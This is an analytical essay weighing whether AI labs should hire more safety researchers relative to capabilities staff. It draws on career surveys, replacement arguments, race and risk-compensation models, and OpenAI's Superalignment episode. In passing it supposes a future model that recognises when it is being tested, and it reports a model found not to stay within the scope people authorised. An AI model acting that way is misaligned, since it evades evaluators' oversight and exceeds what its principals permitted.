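His main argument was that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because safety still had plenty of easy problems to solve and most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". On that estimate, a cohort that sent five people into capabilities would need at most one extra safety researcher to make up for them. Someone at MATS has since suggested that one safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, while allowing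 that ten wasn't unreasonable either.

The comparison with the median researcher is the weak part of this argument. MATS picks technically strong applicants and introduces them to people at the leading laboratories, so those who go into capabilities are unlikely to work on products like image filters. Of the three in the survey who did go into capabilities, two were working on pretraining at Anthropic. If a person in such a job does as much for capabilities as ten median researchers, a safety scholar worth ten median researchers offsets one such person instead of ten. At a ratio of 8:1, MATS would still help safety more than capabilities, but by a factor of eight instead of 80.

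The argument that MATS scholars would have worked in AI anyway is stronger. If many of them would have gone into capabilities, MATS has a high d even though it rarely hires anyone away from a capabilities team.

### Did field-building create the AI companies?

Kidd's critics were worried about individual careers, but a broader dispute broke out under Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal works on a Coefficient Giving team that funds programmes meant to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She argued that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining groups that recruit and train others.

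Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution, perhaps in only a few weeks. This works only if careers can be changed on purpose, so her team asked people what had influenced theirs. In 2023, 60 percent of 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25 percent.

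Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in this survey. Her team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people may have answered with the funder's grants in mind. Most of the influences also date from 2020 to 2022.

Training courses also influence people who would have become safety researchers anyway. One alignment course that ran in 2022 had 123 graduates working roughly full-time on AI safety by 2024, up from 18 when it started. Its organisers estimated that only 20 of the other 105 were doing so because of the course. If that is typical, a funder who counts every graduate who enters the field as an extra researcher overstates a course's effect about five times, although this course may have helped the other 85 start sooner or do better work.

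The sharpest objection came from a commenter who pointed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest talented people in the dangers of AI. The commenter wrote that if those companies count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it led to. That includes a long public record of people taking the danger seriously for unselfish reasons, and a body of thought that the world now uses to decide what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI development.

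Bergal's side similarly replied that without the movement, AI might have arrived somewhat later, but the world would have understood it less and wouldn't have used the extra time well. As for the future, they argued that one more training programme can noticeably enlarge the small group working on catastrophic risks. It can hardly speed up AI, in their view, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

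That reply is convincing about the future of an ordinary programme. It is much harder to say whether field-building has done good so far, because the flow model counts a founder as one person, when a founder can change where many other people work. If a fifth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are capabilities researchers who wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI, the company has added nearly as many people to capabilities as McAleese counted in the whole safety field. But most of them might have joined another laboratory instead, which would make the number far smaller. Founders can be just as important to safety. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wouldn't exist without MATS.

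Habryka thinks some field-building is extremely good and some extremely bad, and that one can often tell which is which in advance. He considers it good when it puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, and bad when it sends them to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming personally powerful.

This is awkward for supporters of a hiring ratio, because it would send more safety-minded people into the companies he has in mind. They would join a safety team but could later move to a capabilities team in the same company, which would probably offer faster promotion. Letting companies meet part of the requirement by paying for posts at outside institutes would reduce this risk, but researchers there would have worse access to the models.

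### Would the laboratory just hire someone else?

Some people who worry about AI still work on capabilities. They often justify this by arguing that if they resigned, the lab would hire someone equally good who cared less about safety. Resigning would then leave the lab with one fewer cautious employee without slowing development.

A member of Lightcone called this badly mistaken, because few people really push the frontier forward, and for jobs at that level the best candidate is often much better than the second best. The member also rejected the idea that a laboratory has to keep up in a race, arguing that winning would mean dying sooner.

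Both sides could accept that the laboratory fills the post, but they disagree about how much the new person gets done. Suppose employers in the model still replace 80 percent of the people they lose, but each replacement does only 60 percent as much work as the person who left. When 30 people leave capabilities, it then loses the output of 15.6 researchers instead of six. After ten safety researchers move the other way, capabilities has lost 5.6 researchers' worth of output overall, instead of gaining four.

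A laboratory can replace everyone who leaves while the field as a whole still shrinks. The laboratory may fill its vacancy by hiring from a rival, which then has a vacancy of its own. This chain ends only when some employer gives up on filling the position or hires someone from outside capabilities research. AI companies are growing so fast, though, that one of them probably hires an outsider fairly soon.

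Any assumption about how easily capabilities researchers can be replaced should apply both to people who join capabilities work and to people who leave it. If they are easy to replace, a safety researcher who joins them does little harm, because someone else would have taken the job, and a worried capabilities researcher who quits has little effect for the same reason. If they are hard to replace, the safety researcher's move is harmful, and so is the worried researcher's decision to stay.

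### Taking a capabilities job to learn

Some people who move to capabilities work don't plan to stay. For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. Several thought it could be worthwhile early in a career. One argued that what a junior employee learns helps safety more than her work advances capabilities. Another said that companies would pursue capabilities so hard anyway that a few more people would make little difference.

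Others disagreed strongly. One respondent thought the harm of bringing AGI closer outweighs any benefit from learning about the work or influencing colleagues, unless the research stays private within a team that understands the danger. Another was less concerned about capabilities work in general than about work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large models cheaper to train, and told students not to worry about their projects.

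Respondents on both sides raised the danger that people who join a laboratory might change their minds about the risk. One wouldn't be surprised if somebody joined to learn, made friends there, came to admire the systems, and ended up believing that the risk was overblown without having heard a good argument for that view. That respondent would approve of someone taking a capabilities job for the training only if the person kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks. Another respondent suspected that people at laboratories come to think alignment is easy partly because it suits them to think so.

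Suppose a researcher could either work on safety for ten years or spend two years in capabilities first and then be 50 percent more productive in safety for the remaining eight. If she returns, the detour produces 12 units of safety research instead of 10, but also two units of capabilities research. If she doesn't return, she contributes ten units to capabilities and none to safety. With X at 0.1, the detour is worthwhile only if the chance that she returns is at least 86 percent. If one in six researchers stayed in capabilities, the detour would be a bad policy, even with this large a productivity gain and this low a value of X.

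### Recruiting from capabilities teams

The opposite plan is to persuade capabilities researchers to switch to safety. A behavioural scientist proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the safety movement try to recruit all of them, starting with one-to-one conversations and training each recruit to bring in others. Because AI companies can outbid almost anyone, he wanted the movement to address prestige as well as pay. He noted that oil companies pay well, but working for one doesn't impress many people.

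A critic replied that he had badly underestimated the difficulty. More than 10,000 people attended a single machine learning conference in 2019, and the total including engineers was in the hundreds of thousands. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. People might find a campaign to seek them out and change their minds strange or even unethical, and telling everyone how powerful AI might become could encourage reckless people to build it.

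The critic also doubted that slowing capabilities was much of a benefit, because one person is a much larger share of the safety field than of the capabilities field. With 1,000 safety and 10,000 capabilities researchers, moving one average person increases safety by 0.1 percent and reduces capabilities by 0.01 percent, so the movement might as well recruit anyone who would be good at safety research.

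A supporter of the plan answered that a few companies and top universities make about 80 percent of the progress, and that fewer than 1,000 people there work on general capabilities. If so, each of them accounts for at least 0.08 percent of progress on average, eight times the share of an average researcher. Persuading one of them to switch to safety would slow capabilities by nearly the same percentage as it would speed up safety. If the laboratory could replace 80 percent of that person's work, the slowdown would drop to about 0.016 percent, and the critic would be right.

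The critic accepted that the smaller number made the project more feasible, but doubted that better arguments would be enough when the old ones had failed. It might work better to prepare for moments when people are ready to listen, such as after an accident or a startling advance. The supporter liked this idea.

The replacement argument affects whom to approach more than whether to recruit. If researchers are interchangeable, a safety team should take the best candidate and pay nothing extra for someone because she comes from capabilities. If the leading few hundred are hard to replace, they are worth long conversations and perhaps the very large offers described earlier. In either case, an experienced recruit can supervise other people fairly soon, which a newcomer can't. If a senior researcher moves to safety and takes on four juniors who would otherwise have had no supervisor, safety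 gains five working researchers, even if her old team replaces her within a week.

A laboratory that transfers its own staff to safety can decide for itself whether to replace them. Under the original assumptions, if it refills 80 percent of their posts, 100 safety hires add four people to capabilities research. If it agrees to leave the posts empty, the same 100 hires remove 20 people from capabilities research, and the laboratory saves 24 salaries.

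## How laboratories and rivals respond to more safety staff

The laboratory could use the 24 salaries it saves to buy chips for its next model, which would help its remaining capabilities researchers get more done. A headcount doesn't measure this sort of response, or how executives react to what their safety researchers achieve. If a system seems safer, executives may release it sooner or build a more powerful one.

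Hiring more safety staff can lead to risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Suppose a laboratory's executives will release any model that they think has at most a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. Their newest model has a 4 percent chance, so they hold it back. A larger safety team then halves that chance, and they release the model. The public's risk from its release has gone from zero to 2 percent. If the executives would have released the model anyway, the same work would have halved the public's risk.

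### When the gain survives

Some people worry that safety research can do harm by weakening a company's reasons to hold back a powerful system. The system might be unprofitable because it fails badly, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby, or the executives might fear for their own lives. Executives tend to count the danger to themselves but not the loss of all future generations, so they will accept far more risk than humanity should. Research that brings the danger just below their limit could lead them to release a system that is still much too dangerous.

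How much harm safety research does by speeding up deployment depends on how AI systems fail. If a system does less damage the closer its goals are to people's, any safety research helps. If failure comes suddenly, safety work could make weak systems reliable and profitable, and the company would expect the next one to behave well too. But the next one might be the first that can tell when someone is testing it. A modest amount of safety research could then be worse than none, because it speeds up deployment without preventing the sudden failure.

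The effect of an extra safety researcher also depends on whether someone else would have done the work. Companies will fix faults that annoy customers anyway, so an extra researcher working on those faults makes little difference. Nobody has much commercial reason to pay for theory about future systems, so an extra theorist adds more. She could also do more harm, if her work is the last thing needed to make a nearly safe system sellable.

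Someone who holds this view might still continue safety research while the question is open, because they think a research programme is easier to stop than to start. That assumption is doubtful, since people who earn their living from a programme will defend it, and a hiring ratio would add many more such people.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. It opens with a hypothetical in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, each company can trade safety for performance. After the breakthrough, a company can build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, and if it doesn't, a rival may. This competition can cancel out the entire safety gain.

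The gain in safety remains when more performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. A company that cares little about safety is probably already pushing performance as far as it can, so a safer method makes its systems safer. A fairly cautious company has held back and can push further, so only a large safety improvement is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement could raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that seldom hold in practice.

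Cautious laboratories are the most likely to adopt a voluntary hiring ratio, but reckless laboratories would benefit more from the safety findings and may not use them. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that financial incentives may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious laboratories, meanwhile, may turn down profitable contracts and lose investment. A legally required ratio would put safety researchers inside reckless laboratories too, but it couldn't make those laboratories listen to them.

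*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the gain from better safety research would be offset by a faster race. Three laboratories race through the 18-month period of the earlier compute scenario, which carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the laboratories keep the same pace, the chance falls to 63 percent. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivity levels Gan tried, the faster race offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain. On these figures, which are assumptions rather than measurements, safety research is still well worth doing.

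Risk compensation is mainly a problem for research that makes a system safer or makes it look safer. Showing that a model deceives its testers makes the model look more dangerous, which should lead executives who care about risk to slow down. A safety team that mostly looks for faults is therefore less likely to speed up deployment than one that mostly fixes them.

### A race in which firms choose between speed and safety

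Rivals affect this decision because a company that waits may lose to one that doesn't. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to reach AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Gan points out, in the paper on allocating compute, that each firm makes this choice only once. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of winning, while spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm's arrival. The winner gets an enormous prize, but a catastrophe harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

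Their main result is that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

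A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its speed divided by everyone's speed, and if it wins, the chance of a disaster is also x. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 1. If N identical firms each choose the best x given what the others do, they all choose

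x = (N − 1) / (3N − 1).

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 by racing. But a firm that stopped while the others kept going would expect to lose 0.27, because it would face the same danger with no chance of winning the prize.

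### A ratio for one firm or for all

Suppose one of the two firms in this game commits to cutting its spending on speed from 20 to 10 percent, and its rival believes it. The rival can now win more easily and has more to lose from a disaster, so it cuts its own spending to about 15 percent. The chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 13 percent, and both firms are better off. The Harris School of Public Policy reports a similar result from the full model, in which one firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

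The effect is weaker with more firms. If one of three firms halves its speed, from 25 to 12.5 percent, the other two slow only to 22.5 percent. The chance of a disaster falls from 25 to 20 percent, and the cautious firm ends up slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. A rule that made all three halve their speed would reduce the chance to 12.5 percent. One firm's commitment therefore reduces the chance of a disaster by about two-fifths as much as the common rule would, compared with two-thirds as much when there are two firms.

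A hiring ratio works like this commitment only if it slows the laboratory down. If a laboratory raises new money to hire 50 safety researchers and keeps all its capabilities researchers, its rivals still face the same competition from it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of those resources on safety, but when there are many, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

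Rivals must also be able to see the restraint. The leading laboratories wouldn't tell Olson how many safety staff they have, and a company can keep its strongest models private for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which firms see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A laboratory that wants its hiring ratio to influence rivals would need to publish audited figures for safety and capabilities staff, and preferably for compute too.

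Even if one laboratory slows down, its rivals may not. In Gan's race model, their response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize for winning relative to what each laboratory would be worth without it. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint and only partly slow down in response to a large one.

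According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. In the simple race game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, while their own previous choice predicted very little. The game is weak evidence about executives with billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that one competitor's recklessness can lead others to act recklessly too.

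If every laboratory must meet the same ratio, none has to fear falling behind by adopting it alone, but the requirement doesn't stop them from racing. In Gan's model, when every laboratory has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The ratio of safety to capability compute still improves from 1:10 to 1:3, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The model exaggerates the increase in capability research because its laboratories don't care about revenue from customers, and a real company could hardly stop serving them.

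In the same model, a common limit on speed has a much larger effect. If the three laboratories jointly chose the pace that suited them best, the 18-month period would stretch to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, and every month it saves improves its chance of taking the prize from the others. A voluntary agreement wouldn't last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The joint pace would nearly halt capability research, leaving it with 0.06 percent of compute, which goes far beyond any proposed hiring ratio.

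The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, like a hiring ratio, sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. A government that wants a hiring ratio to reduce speed as well as add safety work should combine it with a cap on capabilities staff or, better, on the compute they use.

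### When a fixed ratio is not enough

A ratio could also be too low to keep systems as safe as they are now. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study firms that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. In their model, the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster are

A × S^α × p^(−θ),

where S is the compute it spends on safety and p is the performance of its system. Performance grows as P^β, where P is the compute it spends on performance. A is the productivity of safety work, α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

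Suppose α and β are both ½ and θ is 2. A firm that doubles its spending on both safety and performance keeps the same ratio, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent. If it doubles its spending on performance, it has to quadruple its spending on safety to stay equally safe. A firm that grows while keeping a constant ratio becomes less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured these numbers for advanced AI, but a regulator who chose a ratio for today's systems might have to raise it for later ones.

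Jensen and colleagues also examine what happens when one firm gets cheaper compute. This is relevant to charities that might pay for safety staff inside a laboratory, since doing so frees the laboratory's own money for other uses. A modest subsidy can make the race less safe, because the rival takes less care in order to keep up. A very large one makes it safer, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can be more careful. Subsidising a firm that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often does harm. These results aren't general proofs, because they come from solving the model numerically for chosen values. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on firms caring about beating their rivals and not about having powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

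### Findings and the authority to act on them

A safety team can produce findings without having any say over what the company does with them. It may also have little control over its own resources, as OpenAI's best-known promise to its safety researchers shows. In July 2023, the company pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a "Superalignment" team for the work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

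Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. People familiar with the team told Fortune the same month that the team never got close to its promised share of compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

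The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company's total was growing fast. If the total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the promised amount would have been only 5 percent of the company's compute after one year and a little over 1 percent after two, even if the team had received all of it at once. To keep its value, a safety commitment has to be a share of current resources, with an agreed way to calculate it.

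The episode shows that hiring respected safety researchers, and even putting the chief scientist in charge of them, doesn't guarantee that they get what they need. That doesn't make safety hiring pointless. OpenAI broke a promise about chips, not staff, and the researchers who left could work elsewhere, as Leike soon did at Anthropic.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, more people than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted at the company in March. The move shows that a laboratory can shift a large group from products to protective work without a hiring ratio forcing it to.

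The move of 150 product engineers is much weaker evidence about alignment research, since most of them would have to retrain before they could study whether a model has hidden aims. If an auditor counted all 150 as safety staff, Anthropic's total would more than double to 269 without adding any alignment researchers. Because the engineers came from products, the move may not have slowed capabilities research at all.

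In September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a fault found in alignment tests. According to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised. Safety findings can evidently affect a major decision when executives take them seriously, even at a company that had dissolved its Superalignment team two years earlier.

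The case doesn't show that OpenAI needed more safety researchers to reach that decision, or that hiring more would lead to similar decisions. A few good testers may be enough to find such a fault. Executives may have worried about customers and lawsuits as well as catastrophe. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where it could still speed up capabilities research.

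### The dispute over safety jobs inside laboratories

Some critics think safety researchers shouldn't work at the leading laboratories at all. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that such research helps companies turn models into products, and that a visible safety team helps them recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. A discovery about a dangerous capability may also give colleagues the idea of building it. And managers under competitive pressure can tell a safety researcher to do other work or leave.

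Ellen also thinks the usual focus on one person's decision is too narrow. If the career charity 80,000 Hours stopped recommending jobs at these laboratories, a whole community would learn that its advisers no longer trusted the companies. Ellen would accept less talented people taking the jobs as a result.

80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at a laboratory, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. In its published advice, however, it tells people to take an "enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. One reader asked whether the charity's reputation for doing good improves the reputation of the companies whose jobs it advertises. This worry is fair, and it applies more to a large organisation's recommendation than to one researcher's choice.

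Another reader applied the replacement argument to safety jobs. If a worried person turned one down, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the company would still advertise its safety team. The reader added that employees influence one another's beliefs, so a company without worried employees would become more complacent. The reader even thought that worried people might do more good on capabilities teams, because they would see more of what the company was building and colleagues would find their fears harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's.

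The reader's argument is weaker for capabilities jobs than for safety jobs, because an engineer on a capabilities team makes the systems more powerful every day but may never get a chance to warn people.

Much of the disagreement is about whether insiders will speak out. Supporters of working inside say that employees can record their objections, and that only they will have the evidence to expose a company that becomes reckless. They would accept even a largely ceremonial safety job for that reason, and because the company's internal politics might change. Ellen had not heard of anyone at these laboratories blowing the whistle, and doubted that people who stayed quiet about present harms would speak up later. A supporter answered that there was nothing to reveal yet, because everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI and current systems couldn't threaten humanity. Ellen thought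 that waiting for a system that could would leave too little time to act.

OpenAI's broken pledge gives each side some support. The public knows about it because Leike and other former employees talked, and a former researcher told Goldman how many of the AGI safety staff had left. Outsiders could not have learned this from job advertisements or LinkedIn. But Leike spoke publicly only as he was leaving, after the team had already gone without much of the compute it had been promised.

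A higher ratio could make dissent harder to ignore. If the hypothetical laboratory's 50 safety researchers threatened to resign over a release, it would risk losing about 5 percent of its research staff. With 200 safety researchers and the same 1,000 capabilities researchers, it would risk losing 17 percent. But the safety researchers might not make the threat, since each might have to give up more than a million dollars a year in shares.
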